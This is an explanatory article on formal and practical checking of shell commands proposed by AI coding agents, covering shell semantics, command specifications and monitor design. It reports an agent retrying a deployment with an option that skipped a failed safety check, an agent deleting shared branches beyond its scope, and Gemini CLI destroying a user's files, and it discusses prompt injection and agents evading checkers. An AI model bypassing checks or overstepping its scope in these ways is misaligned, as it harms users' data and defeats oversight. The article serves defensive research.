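# Formal checking of shell commands proposed by AI agents, and its limits

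## What a shell command can do and what it means to check one

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that carries out the actions the model outputs. Agents that write programs or operate computers act largely through the shell, a program such as bash that reads a line of text, rewrites it by fixed rules and starts other programs. One line can compile a project or search ten thousand files, but it can also delete a folder that nobody has backed up or send a password to a stranger's server. Formal checking of shell commands means comparing what a command would do with a policy, using a method that has provable properties. A policy is an explicit, machine-readable rule about which actions or sequences of actions an agent may take. Much of the theory predates language models and comes from operating-system security in the 1970s and later attempts to describe the shell's behaviour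 exactly.

The shell is appealing because its programs can be very short. Greenberg, Kallas and Vasilakis (2021), in *Unix Shell Programming*, give the example of a temperature analysis that takes over 100 lines of Java but only 48 characters of shell. They also warn that a single typo could erase entire hard drives, and they explain why the shell is hard to reason about. A line can start any program, written in any language, with any behaviour. What the line does depends on things that keep changing, such as the current folder, the files in it and the values of variables. The official description of the shell and its common utilities is also about 300 pages long.

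### One request through the loop

Suppose a developer types "remove the old build files". Build files are a compiler's intermediate output, and deleting them is routine because the compiler can make them again. The request goes first to the harness. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, uses this word for everything around the model, including the tools, the permission prompts and the code that runs the cycle of prompts and replies. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the current folder and shell, and the developer's request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. For the shell tool, the arguments include the command,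 the folder to run it in and a time limit.

When a model proposes a shell command, nothing on the disk has changed yet. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) stress in *From model to agent* that a model only proposes a tool call and cannot execute it. Every method of checking depends on this gap between proposal and execution.

The model might first propose `ls build` to list the folder. The harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model then proposes `rm -r build/old`, and the harness passes the line to the shell. The shell performs expansion, which rewrites variables, wildcards and embedded commands into the final words of the command. It then starts `rm`, an external command, meaning a separate program whose behaviour the shell's own rules do not describe. `rm` cannot change the disk directly, so it makes system calls, which are requests to the operating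 system's kernel, one for each file it deletes. Other everyday programs also work through system calls. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) lists the calls behind two of them: `cp` opens a file, reads it and writes the copy, while `curl`, which transfers data over a network, opens a file, reads it, connects to a server and sends the data.

The kernel checks that the developer's account may delete these files, then deletes them. `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, so the harness appends an empty result and queries the model again. The model replies with a sentence such as "I removed the old build files", which ends the turn. A longer task can take hundreds of tool calls first.

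Everything important here was a side effect, meaning something the command changed or sent beyond its printed output. Side effects include network traffic and changes to files, processes and privileges. An execution's trace is the ordered list of actions it performs, and a policy can apply to the whole trace. For example, a policy might allow reading a secret file and allow uploading a report, but forbid uploading the report after reading the file.

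### Where a check can stand

The simplest arrangement is to have a person review each proposed command before it runs, but this works badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they get. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The exact figures call for some caution because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic offers the automatic alternative, but they suggest why people want software to do the checking.

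A checker is software that gives a verdict (allow, ask or deny) before a command runs. The check is static if the checker reaches its verdict without running anything. A monitor evaluates a command's effects as they happen. The path that `rm -r build/old` took has several places for a checker or a monitor.

The earliest thing a checker can examine is the command's text. Comparing it with a list of suspicious phrases takes very little computation, but a rule against `rm -r` will also stop a command that only prints the sentence "never use rm -r".

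A checker can next parse the line to work out which word names the program, which words are options or file names, and where the output goes. CARE, built for agents' shell commands by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), works mainly at this level. It receives one command and a few facts needed to interpret file paths, such as the project folder and where links lead, but not the user's request or the conversation.

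A trial run goes further by executing the command on a copy-on-write layer. Programs read the real files, but their writes go into a separate layer that the system can keep or throw away. Tether, built by Sistla and colleagues, does this while recording system calls and holding outgoing network requests at a local proxy. It releases the results only if the policy permits every action so far. A monitor can also watch system calls during an ordinary run and stop the program at the first forbidden one, but the earlier calls will already have taken effect.

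The last place is the kernel's permission boundary. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes how an operating system authorises each request by a process to act on a file or a network socket. A folder that the agent's account cannot write to stays intact however the model phrases its command. Networks can have a similar boundary. Xu and colleagues explain that all outbound traffic from OpenAI's hosted containers passes through a proxy with a list of approved destinations.

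Checking a command at a later stage provides more information. The text `make clean` reveals almost nothing about what the command will do, because the instructions are in a file that the project supplies. A trial run shows which files the command would delete. However, a later check takes more resources, and some effects, such as a message sent to another machine, cannot be undone.

### Mistakes, planted instructions and an agent's own aims

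How good a check has to be depends on where the bad command comes from.

Honest mistakes are the most common source of harmful commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches". The user may have meant the branches (parallel lines of work) on their own machine, but the agent listed those on the shared server and issued a delete command. The article distinguishes this kind of overeagerness from misjudgement, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. A checker can treat both the same way, because nobody is trying to defeat it in either case.

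In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in a web page, a file or a program's output, and the agent's model acts on them as if its user had written them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces the problem to the fact that language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. It suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", which has legitimate powers that a third party can trick it into using. The resulting command comes from the same agent, through the same channel, as any other command.

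Finally, the model may pursue a goal of its own. It could then choose its commands based on knowledge of how the check works.

Relying on a list of suspicious phrases means assuming that harmful commands are honest mistakes, because the list matches the forms that people and models use when they have no reason to avoid them. That assumption can fail even when the agent isn't hostile, because an agent usually tries again after a denial and can end up searching for a way past the check. Anthropic records one such case, in which a deployment command failed a safety check and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check.

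Checkers that parse the command aim to handle stronger threats but rely on other defences. Liu and colleagues include prompt injection among the threats to CARE, and they assume that the machine separately enforces file permissions and isolation. For Tether, Sistla and colleagues assume a worst-case adversary who can make the agent issue any command and who knows the full policy. They also assume that the monitor, the kernel and the tracing machinery stay intact.

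The kernel boundary requires no assumption about the agent's motive, and for that reason it does little to prevent honest mistakes. If the agent is allowed to delete files in the project, the kernel will let it delete the wrong ones. A proved policy has the same limitation when it permits an action that goes against the user's intention.

### Ten commands and two checkers

In a made-up example, a policy lets a command delete files only inside the folder `build` and bars it from sending anything over the network, and two checkers apply that policy. The word-list checker denies any line that contains `rm -r` or `scp` (a program that copies files to another machine). The cautious checker allows a command only when the checker has a full description of what the program does and that description fits the policy.

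| Command | What it would do | Policy | Word-list checker | Cautious checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ls build` | list files | permits | allow | allow |
| `grep TODO src/main.c` | search a file | permits | allow | allow |
| `rm build/app.o` | delete one build file | permits | allow | allow |
| `rm -r build/old` | delete a folder of build files | permits | deny | allow |
| `make clean` | empty `build` | permits | allow | deny |
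| `python report.py` | print a summary | permits | allow | deny |
| `rm -r src` | delete the source code | forbids | deny | deny |
| `scp log.txt backup:` | copy a file to another machine | forbids | deny | deny |
| `git push` | send work to a server | forbids | allow | deny |
| `python tidy.py` | delete `src` through a bug | forbids | allow | deny |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful commands that a checker blocks. The word list blocks two of four, and the cautious checker blocks all four. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless commands that a checker blocks, which is one of six (17%) for the word list and two of six (33%) for the cautious checker. Some authors report the miss rate instead, which is 100% minus the detection rate.

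The cautious checker has no description of what `make clean` or `python report.py` does, so it over-approximates, assuming every effect that might occur, even those that don't. Monitors also over-approximate. When a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that the second now contains data from the first, even if the written bytes had nothing to do with it.

A checker is sound if it never allows an action that its policy forbids, within a stated model. A single counterexample, such as `git push`, is enough to show that the word list is unsound. Ten correct denials would not show that the cautious checker is sound. That requires an argument that its descriptions cover every effect of every program it allows, and any such argument has premises. For example, a proof that `rm build/app.o` deletes a file inside `build` assumes that `build` is a real folder. If a colleague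 has replaced it with a link to a folder elsewhere, the proof is still valid, but its premise is false and the command deletes a file in the other folder. Soundness alone also doesn't make a checker useful, since a checker that denies everything is sound. Greenberg and colleagues argue that analysing a shell command in advance is either unsound, because it assumes that the state of the machine will not change before the command runs, or ineffective, because it assumes the worst about everything that could change.

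### The reference monitor

The standard account of what a trustworthy check requires comes from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, so it had to plan for a legitimate user who writes hostile programs. Anyone who gives an agent a shell is in a similar position. Anderson judged that existing systems were no help because their designers had assumed a benign environment and built controls against accidents and errors.

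Anderson's remedy, the reference monitor, checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that implements it must meet three conditions. It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise its decisions can't be trusted. It must always be invoked, and any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security mechanism and needs the same scrutiny. It must also be small enough for complete analysis and testing, which *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) equates with being capable of proof. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system did not meet all three. Its hardware confined each user program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while working for a user. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor did not solve the problem, because it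 and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze and test completely.

The same conditions are hard to meet for agents. Codex's sandbox, as Bolin notes, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits, so even a perfect check on shell commands would never be invoked for them. Tampering is a concern because an agent that edits files could edit its own permission settings, and Anthropic has a default rule against this. Size is the hardest condition. Tether relies on the kernel, the tracing layer, the disposable file system, the network proxy, the code that interprets system calls and the proof software. A modern kernel is far larger than GCOS III, so at best only the central policy engine is small in Anderson's sense. A model judge, a language model asked whether a command should run,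 is far too large to meet the condition.

### A theorem and a count

A formal guarantee is a theorem about a model, which here means a mathematical description of commands, effects and rules. The theorem holds for every case the model covers, including cases nobody has thought of. Anderson also asked for a demonstration that the system as built corresponds to the model. Testing could not replace either the proof or this demonstration. Anderson wrote that if a team of hired attackers finds no way in, all one can say is that the security state of the system is unknown.

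The evidence for Tether includes both proofs and detection rates measured on samples. Sistla and colleagues proved properties of their policy language in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies proofs. One theorem establishes that a denied action leaves the recorded security state unchanged. The proofs do not cover the translation from observed system calls into the actions used in the theorems, which the researchers tested with fuzzing, meaning automatically generated inputs. They also ran Tether on two collections of agent runs. It blocked every in-scope attack, along with 2.3% of harmless runs in one collection and 5.0% in the other. The in-scope attacks exclude those that work through databases or background services that Tether does not trace, and those that break no rule about where data may flow.

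Measured miss rates also depend on the sample. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a model that judges actions, missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. With only 52 real cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the 17% is roughly 9% to 30%. After improvements, the classifier missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks, but Anthropic warns against treating that as the miss rate on real traffic.

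Summary scores can be as misleading as small samples. CARE reaches an F1 score of 85.64% with 0.91% false positives. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of blocked commands that were harmful. If the test set holds equal numbers of harmful and harmless commands, these figures imply that CARE detects about 76% of the harmful ones and misses roughly one in four.

Far less than half of real traffic is harmful, so even with a low false-positive rate, most alarms can be false. Auto mode's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, or about 40. If ten actions in a stream of that size were dangerous and the classifier caught eight, about 40 of its 48 alarms would be false.

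## How the shell turns text into actions

The shell rewrites a command before running it, so the program often receives different words from the ones in the original text. POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, sets the order of the rewriting steps. A checker that reads commands has to reproduce these steps or at least make safe assumptions about their result.

### From a line to a running program

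The shell first splits the line into tokens. Spaces separate ordinary words, while operators such as `>` and `;` form tokens of their own. The shell then parses the tokens into a syntax tree that records the words in each command and where its output goes.

The shell then performs expansion. *Executable Formal Semantics for the POSIX Shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2020) explains that this has four stages in POSIX. In the first, the shell makes four kinds of replacement, working from left to right. Tilde expansion turns `~` into the path of the user's home folder. Parameter expansion replaces `$dir` with the value of the variable `dir`. Command substitution runs the command inside `$(date)` and inserts its output. Arithmetic expansion turns `$((2+3))` into 5. The second stage, field splitting, cuts the results into separate words wherever they contain unquoted spaces. The third, wildcard expansion,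 replaces a pattern such as `*.o` with the names of the matching files. Finally, quote removal strips the quotation marks from the original command.

Suppose the variable `opts` holds `-f -v`, which makes `rm` delete without asking and list what it deletes. The variable `dir` holds `old build`, the name of a folder that contains `a.o`, `b.o` and `notes.txt`. Bash would then process a clean-up line as follows, with each word in its own box.

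| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Line as typed | `rm $opts "$dir"/*.o > log.txt` |
| Tokens | `rm`, `$opts`, `"$dir"/*.o`, `>`, `log.txt` |
| Syntax tree | command: `rm`, `$opts`, `"$dir"/*.o`; output goes to: `log.txt` |
| Tilde, parameter, command and arithmetic expansion | `rm`, `-f -v`, `"old build"/*.o` |
| Field splitting | `rm`, `-f`, `-v`, `"old build"/*.o` |
| Wildcard expansion | `rm`, `-f`, `-v`, `"old build"/a.o`, `"old build"/b.o` |
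| Quote removal | `rm`, `-f`, `-v`, `old build/a.o`, `old build/b.o` |
| Redirection | same words; the shell opens `log.txt` and empties it |
| Execution | `rm` starts with these five words |

The quotation marks prevent field splitting and wildcard expansion, so `old build` stays in one piece, while the unquoted `-f -v` becomes two options. Greenberg and Blatt give a smaller example, in a folder with files named `a`, `b` and `c`. If `x` holds `a b`, then `ls $x` lists two files, but `ls "$x"` looks for a single file called `a b` and fails.

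The shell builds the syntax tree before expansion begins, so if a variable's value contains `>` or `;`, the shell treats that character as ordinary text, not as a redirection or command separator. Wildcards work differently, because the shell looks for them in the results of earlier expansion stages. An unquoted `$x` can therefore become a list of files even when the line contains no `*`. If no file matches a pattern, POSIX shells leave the pattern unchanged.

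The shell carries out redirection itself, before it starts the program. In `sort names.txt > names.txt`, which someone might write to sort a file in place, the shell empties `names.txt` before `sort` can read it. A checker that considers only what `sort` does would miss the loss.

The shell has to interpret even the first word of a command, which may name a built-in command, a function defined earlier in the session, or an executable file in one of the folders that the variable `PATH` lists. POSIX calls the basic unit, a command with its assignments and redirections, a "simple command". Greenberg and Blatt consider it the most complex part of evaluation. The standard has an eleven-point outline for determining what the first word refers to.

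### The Steam accident

In January 2015 the press reported that a script belonging to Steam, a games store and launcher, had wiped the drives of Linux users. The script was supposed to delete an old installation. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, reduce the bug to two lines:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
rm -fr "$STEAMROOT"/*
```

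The first line tries to find the folder that contains the script. `$0` holds the path used to start the script, and `%/*` removes the last slash and everything after it. The shell changes to the resulting folder and, if that succeeds, prints the folder's full path, which becomes the value of `STEAMROOT`. The second line deletes everything in that folder.

The outcome depends on how the script was started. If a user runs `sh upd.sh` from the script's folder, `$0` contains no slash.

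| | Started as `/home/jcarb/.steam/upd.sh` | Started as `upd.sh` |
|---|---|---|
| `${0%/*}` becomes | `/home/jcarb/.steam` | `upd.sh` |
| `cd` | succeeds | fails, because `upd.sh` is not a folder |
| `STEAMROOT` holds | `/home/jcarb/.steam` | nothing |
| Clean-up line after parameter expansion | `rm -fr "/home/jcarb/.steam"/*` | `rm -fr ""/*` |
| The wildcard matches | the contents of the Steam folder | `/etc`, `/home` and the rest of the root folder |

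If the variable is empty, the path becomes `/*`, and `rm` deletes every file that the user has permission to delete. The variable was quoted, as guides to shell programming recommend, but quoting doesn't prevent this.

A small change to the clean-up line would have stopped it:

```
rm -fr "${STEAMROOT:?}"/*
```

The `:?` makes the shell report an error if the variable is unset or empty, and a shell running a script then exits before it starts `rm`. The colon is essential because `STEAMROOT` was set to the empty string, and `?` alone causes an error only if the variable is unset.

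The problem was also detectable earlier, from the first line's exit status (the number that shows whether a command succeeded). When a line contains only an assignment, its exit status is that of the command substitution inside it, so the failed `cd` made the whole line fail. The script carried on, but the shell option `errexit`, which ends a script at most failures, would have stopped it there.

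The `:?` guard catches only an empty value, so the line would still delete from the root if `STEAMROOT` held `/`. A stronger fix from Lazarek and colleagues finds the real location of `"$STEAMROOT/"` and deletes only if this is not `/`. They compare it with a nearly identical script that has `=` in place of `!=` because of a typo, and so deletes only when the location is the root. ShellCheck, a widely used tool that searches scripts for suspicious patterns, warns about the original bug and suggests the `:?` guard. It does not detect that the stronger fix is safe or that the version with the typo is certain to be wrong. To tell the two scripts apart, a tool has to follow the possible values of `STEAMROOT` through the condition, which requires an exact account of what each shell construct does.

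### Smoosh, an executable definition of the shell

Greenberg and Blatt wrote Smoosh, a formal semantics of the POSIX shell, meaning a mathematical definition of what every shell program does. It is also executable, so people can use it as a working shell and test it against other shells.

The definition starts from a state, written σ, which contains everything the shell has to remember. This includes the variables and which of them are read-only, the functions and aliases, the current folder, the last command's exit status, the shell options, the background jobs, and the instructions for handling signals from the operating system. In the Steam script, the state includes the value of `$0` and the empty `STEAMROOT`.

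Rules then describe how the shell moves from one state to the next in small steps. For expansion, a rule has the form

σ, es → σ′, b, es′

where es is the current stage of expansion and es′ is the next one. The state may change from σ to σ′ on the way, and b records whether the step ran a command substitution. There are seven possible stages: start, expand, split, path, quote, done and error. To expand `"$STEAMROOT"/*`, Smoosh looks up the variable in the expand stage, applies field splitting in the split stage, searches for matching files in the path stage, and removes the quotation marks in the quote stage. Only the expand stage can lead to an error, and this is where the `:?` guard acts.

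To perform command substitution, the shell creates a pipe, which is a channel between two processes, and starts a copy of itself called a subshell. The subshell runs the inner command and writes the output into the pipe. The original shell reads all the output, waits for the subshell to finish, removes any line breaks at the end and inserts the text into the word it was expanding. Changes the subshell makes to files persist, but changes to its variables or current folder do not affect the original shell, so the `cd` in the Steam script could not change the folder in which the rest of the script ran.

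Evaluation has similar rules, of the form

σ, b✓, c → σ′, c′

where c is the command that remains to be run. The mark b✓ records whether some surrounding construct will check the exit status, in which case `errexit` should not end the script. For example, `! c` means "run c and reverse its result". Smoosh takes steps in c until it finishes, then changes an exit status of 0 (success) to 1 and any other status to 0. For a simple command, Smoosh expands the arguments, then expands and performs the redirections, then handles the assignments, and finally looks up the command.

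The two functions that contain these steps come to 1,034 lines of code, short enough for a person to read. The preprint *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) reports 10,814 lines for the whole system, compared with 14,633 for dash, a small shell that Debian and Ubuntu use to run system scripts.

A semantics is useful for checking commands only if it matches the shells that people run. Greenberg and Blatt ran Smoosh and other shells through three test suites: the official POSIX suite, the suite from a shell library called Modernish, and their own. The table gives the number of failures.

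| Tests | Smoosh | bash | dash | zsh | mksh | ksh93 | yash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSIX (418) | 0 | 4 | 20 | could not run | 35 | 23 | 22 |
| Modernish (312) | 1 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 17 | 1 |
| Greenberg and Blatt's own (161) | 0 | 30 | 42 | 52 | 34 | 41 | 43 |

Smoosh's scores depend partly on how Greenberg and Blatt developed it. They used the tests to find and fix bugs in Smoosh, and in at least two places they deliberately made it satisfy outdated tests. Some of their own tests are too strict, for example by requiring particular wording in an error message, and they found ten bugs in the official tests, all later confirmed. The other shells' scores are for the versions in Debian 9, not current releases. Still, the comparison shows that no two of these shells can be assumed to behave identically.

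Smoosh describes what the shell does up to the point where it starts an external command. Once the shell has worked out the command's final words, it makes a system call, `execve`, that replaces a copy of the shell with the requested program. When Smoosh is used as an ordinary shell, it makes the real call and the program runs. It can also simulate the operating system, but in that mode it cannot run external programs. The simulation includes a tree of files and folders, so Smoosh could work out which names `/*` stands for, but a description of what `rm` does to them has to come from elsewhere.

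The simulation also follows only one path through a script. When a decision depends on an unknown value, the simulation treats the value as empty or substitutes a default. It can therefore show what one run does, but not that every run is safe.

### Why parsing is hard

Smoosh uses dash's parser to turn text into a syntax tree instead of defining that step itself. The parser mishandles characters outside the basic English set, which causes Smoosh's only failure in the Modernish tests. Greenberg and Blatt add that the parser does not support common extensions such as bash's `[[` tests.

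In most programming languages, a parser can turn a whole file into a tree before anything runs. Shells instead read some text, run it and then read more, so running one line can change how the shell parses the next.

Aliases are the clearest example. After `alias ll='ls -l'`, the shell replaces `ll` at the start of a command with `ls -l`. It does this while it is still reading tokens, and the new text can contain operators and keywords, so an alias can change the structure of the syntax tree. If a script defines an alias only when some other program succeeds, the correct tree for the following lines depends on what that program does. By default, bash ignores aliases when it runs a script, whereas dash applies them. Greenberg and Blatt also found that dash mishandled an alias with an empty definition.

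Whether the shell treats a word as a keyword depends on the word's position. The word `fi` closes an `if` block, but `echo fi` simply prints it. A parser also cannot find the end of a command substitution by looking for the next closing bracket, because the text inside is a complete shell program that may itself contain brackets. The `eval` command joins its arguments into a string and parses that string as a new program, whose text may not exist until `eval` runs.

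Using the real shell to expand a line and then inspecting the final words is a risky way for a checker to avoid these problems, because expansion can have side effects. `${x=5}` gives `x` a value if it has none, `$((y += 1))` changes `y`, and a command substitution can start any program. Expanding an unknown line might therefore cause the damage the checker was meant to prevent. Greenberg and colleagues face the same difficulty in their proposal for Jash, a system that speeds up shell commands by examining them just before they run. Jash needs the values of variables, but they caution that it must not expand anything early if doing so would have side effects.

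Some tools nevertheless parse scripts without running them. In 2018, Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod and Treinen built Morbig, a static parser for the POSIX shell. The CoLiS project translates Morbig's syntax trees into a much smaller shell-like language that is easier to analyse. Greenberg and Blatt report that CoLiS's interpreter passed only 8 of their 161 tests, mostly because it lacked features such as assignments within commands. Even so, CoLiS had already found numerous bugs in Debian packages' maintenance scripts. A bug-finding tool can be useful while covering only part of the language, but a command checker with partial coverage must also recognise when a command falls outside that part, and deny it or ask the user.

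### When two parsers disagree

POSIX allows shells to behave differently in some cases. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 places relevant to the shell where the standard uses the word "unspecified" for behaviour and 17 where it uses "undefined". In one of their examples, a loop calls a function containing `break`, the command for leaving a loop. Most shells ignore the `break` because the loop is outside the function, and run the rest of the function. Zsh and the old version of bash that came with macOS leave the loop immediately. A checker modelled on one group would predict the wrong sequence of commands for the other.

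Shells also interpret ordinary lines differently. By default, zsh does not split an unquoted variable into separate words. In the clean-up example, which deletes two files in bash, zsh would pass `-f -v` to `rm` as a single word, and `rm` would reject it as an invalid option and delete nothing. If no file matched `*.o`, zsh would stop with an error instead of passing on the pattern.

Other disagreements are bugs. Felici, Pozzi and Furia (2024) searched for them with *ShellFuzzer*, a tool that automatically generates large numbers of shell scripts. It has one generator for valid scripts and two for scripts with deliberate errors, so whether a shell should accept each script is known in advance. They ran it mainly on mksh, the default shell on Android, in three twelve-hour sessions. It produced more than 200,000 alerts, which they reduced to 11 distinct alerts. Eight of these were genuine problems,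 and mksh's maintainer confirmed seven.

Five of the confirmed problems were logic errors, all from invalid scripts. For instance, mksh accepted the arithmetic expression `((3+3`, which has unbalanced brackets. The other two were memory errors that also affected bash 5.0. None of the valid scripts made mksh report a syntax error, but the generator used only part of the language and deliberately left out destructive commands.

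Felici and colleagues found that the logic errors affected only mksh. However, they tried other shells only on scripts that had already raised an alert in mksh. They would have missed any script that mksh handled correctly and bash did not, so the experiment cannot show how often shells disagree.

Two of ShellFuzzer's alerts show why it is hard to say which parser is right. In one, the tool removed most of an `if` block and wrongly classified the result as invalid. The leftover `fi` had become an argument to `echo`, so the script was valid. In the other, the script contained `shift -0`. POSIX requires the number after `shift` to be unsigned, but shells have traditionally accepted a signed zero, and the maintainers of mksh chose to keep accepting it. A parser that followed the standard exactly would reject a line that mksh runs.

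This kind of mismatch is more serious for a checker than rejecting a valid command. If the checker treats a syntax error as harmless on the grounds that the shell won't run the line, a more lenient shell may run it anyway. The safer rule is to deny any command the checker cannot parse, although this also blocks some harmless commands.

If a checker parses a command line differently from the shell, it analyzes a different program from the one the shell runs. It may split the line into different commands or attach a file name to the wrong operation, and then correctly analyze a syntax tree that the shell never builds. A proof that the checker is sound does not rule out this error, because the proof assumes that the two parsers agree.

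Using the shell's own parser removes much of this risk, as long as the harness runs the command in the same shell. This is easy to get wrong because, as Greenberg and colleagues point out, one machine usually has several shells, with a minimal one for startup scripts and often bash for interactive work. A checker built on a bash parser can misread a command that the harness sends to `/bin/sh`, which on Debian and Ubuntu is dash. The version and settings also have to match, since an option or an alias from a startup file can change the result.

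## Predicting what a command will change

Parsing and expanding a command line exactly as the shell does is not enough to predict how it will change the disk. The shell handles `ls notes.txt` and `rm notes.txt` the same way, by finding the named program and starting it with one argument, but only `rm` deletes the file.

Options can change what a command does. `rm build` fails if `build` is a folder, while `rm -r build` deletes the folder and everything in it. The effect also depends on the files already on the disk, so `cp report.txt old.txt` may create a new file or overwrite an existing one. Some commands also start other programs. `sudo` runs another command with higher privileges, `xargs` builds and runs commands from the text it receives, and `git commit` runs any scripts the user has set up to run at each commit.

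A checker therefore needs command specifications, which formally describe what each external command needs and what it changes, for each set of options. The usual notation is the Hoare triple, {P} c {Q}, which means that if the precondition P holds before command c runs, the postcondition Q holds afterwards. Lazarek and colleagues (2025) give a triple for `rm -f -r` with one path. The precondition is that the path leads to a file or folder, and the postcondition is that nothing exists there and the exit status is 0.

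### A specification for `mv`

The command `mv` moves and renames files, and it is harder to specify than it looks. In its simplest form, `mv s t`, there are no options and the source `s` is an ordinary file. Let F be the file tree, a function that gives each path one of three values: absent, folder, or file(c), where c is the file's content. Let b be the last part of the path `s`, so if `s` is `notes/a.txt`, then b is `a.txt`. The notation F[p ↦ v] means the tree F with the value at path p set to v.

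| Target `t` | Precondition | Resulting file tree |
|---|---|---|
| existing folder | F(s) = file(c), F(t) = folder, F(t/b) ≠ folder | F[s ↦ absent, t/b ↦ file(c)] |
| existing file | F(s) = file(c), F(t) = file(d) | F[s ↦ absent, t ↦ file(c)] |
| absent | F(s) = file(c), F(t) = absent, F(parent of t) = folder | F[s ↦ absent, t ↦ file(c)] |

In every case, the source and destination must be different files, and the user's account must have permission to change the folders involved.

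If `t` is a folder, `mv` puts the file inside it and keeps the file's name. Otherwise, `t` becomes the file's new name. If a file called `t` already existed, its content d appears nowhere in the resulting tree, so the move has destroyed it. A move into a folder can cause the same loss if the folder already holds a file with the same name.

Suppose a folder contains `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt`, with contents A, B and C. Someone moves the files one at a time to `archive`, which may not exist.

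| Command | If `archive` is an empty folder | If `archive` is absent |
|---|---|---|
| `mv a.txt archive` | the folder holds `a.txt` | a file called `archive` holds A |
| `mv b.txt archive` | the folder holds `a.txt` and `b.txt` | `archive` holds B, and A is lost |
| `mv c.txt archive` | the folder holds all three files | `archive` holds C, and A and B are lost |

With ordinary permissions, all three commands succeed and print nothing, whether or not the folder exists. Each is reasonable by itself. The loss comes from running all three when the folder is missing.

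Small changes to the commands would prevent this. `mv a.txt b.txt c.txt archive` fails if `archive` isn't a folder, because three files cannot share one name. `mv a.txt archive/` also fails, because the final slash requires a folder. A full specification would need more cases for these forms and for options such as `-n`, which stops `mv` from replacing existing files.

How many cases a specification needs depends on the policy. *Statically Analyzing Shell Scripts and Their Effects in Context* (Narsipur) describes Shseer, an analyser from Brown University with a similar specification for `cp`. When the source is an ordinary file, the specification distinguishes only between a target that is a folder and one that isn't. Shseer does not track file contents, so the specification can treat an existing target file and an absent one alike. This is enough to predict which paths will exist afterwards,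 but not whether the copy will overwrite anything, so a policy against losing data needs a separate case for a target file that already exists.

### The Gemini CLI accident

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, reported losing files while using Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He had asked it to move all the files from his earlier coding experiments into a new folder, according to a press report quoted on Slashdot. According to *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, the agent misinterpreted a failed attempt to create the folder and carried on as if the folder existed. Its move commands reportedly overwrote all but one file.

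A press account in the AI Incident Database adds that the agent had noticed it could not rename the folder it was working in. The agent sensibly suggested creating a new folder and moving the files there. It then ran `mkdir` to create the folder and did not recognise that the command had failed.

Gupta posted his account on the forum Hacker News under the name anuraag2601, in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. The discussion there quotes Gemini's explanation that `mkdir` had probably failed silently and the moves had sent the files to an unknown location. A commenter in another forum thread, *Another AI fail*, objected that this explanation made no sense.

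The specification for `mv` suggests a better explanation. If the agent moved the files one at a time, using `mv` or a command with the same rules, each file would have taken the name of the missing folder and replaced the one before it. Only the last file would have survived, which matches the report that all but one were overwritten. This explanation is unconfirmed, but it doesn't require the files to have gone anywhere unknown.

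A checker with this specification could have caught the mistake by inspecting the disk before each move. Before the first, it would have found that the destination did not exist and predicted a harmless rename. Before the second, it would have found a file at the destination and predicted that the move would destroy it. The checker would have needed only a policy that forbade overwriting files, not information about what the user wanted.

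### From one command to a whole script

Scripts are harder to check because the outcome of one command determines what the next will do. ABash, which Karl Mazurak and Steve Zdancewic published in 2007, was an early attempt. It uses abstract interpretation, which replaces exact values with coarse descriptions, such as the number of words a variable might expand to, so that one analysis covers many possible runs. Li (2026), in *Engineering a Regular-Type System for Unix and Linux Shell*, describes ABash as targeting errors in expansion and word splitting, particularly those that could let an outsider inject code. ABash does not analyze changes to files.

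The CoLiS project concentrated on files instead. It translates scripts into a smaller shell-like language and uses symbolic execution to look for dangerous or unwanted changes that Debian's package maintenance scripts might make. Symbolic execution means working through a program with symbols in place of unknown values and following each branch the program might take. CoLiS also has a formally verified interpreter, but the proof covers only the smaller language, so any conclusion about the original script depends on the translation being correct.

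*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, 2026) describes SaSh, a system that combines reasoning about expansion with reasoning about files. Like Smoosh, SaSh tracks the shell's own state. It also records whether each path is a file, a folder, deleted or unknown, and marks whether the script has read it. SaSh does not track file contents, so it uses this mark to estimate whether deleting or overwriting a file would lose data.

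When SaSh cannot work out a word exactly, it keeps only the word's known beginning, its known ending and the range of words that might result from splitting it. This is enough to find a common error. If a script contains `rm $1/usr` and the value of `$1` is unknown, the unquoted text might split into several words, one of them `/usr`. `rm` would then try to delete a system folder.

SaSh's command specifications have three parts: what the command requires, what is true if it succeeds, and what is true if it fails. For `rm -r`, the path must be a folder or a file that the script has already read. The path is deleted if the command succeeds, and nothing changes if it fails.

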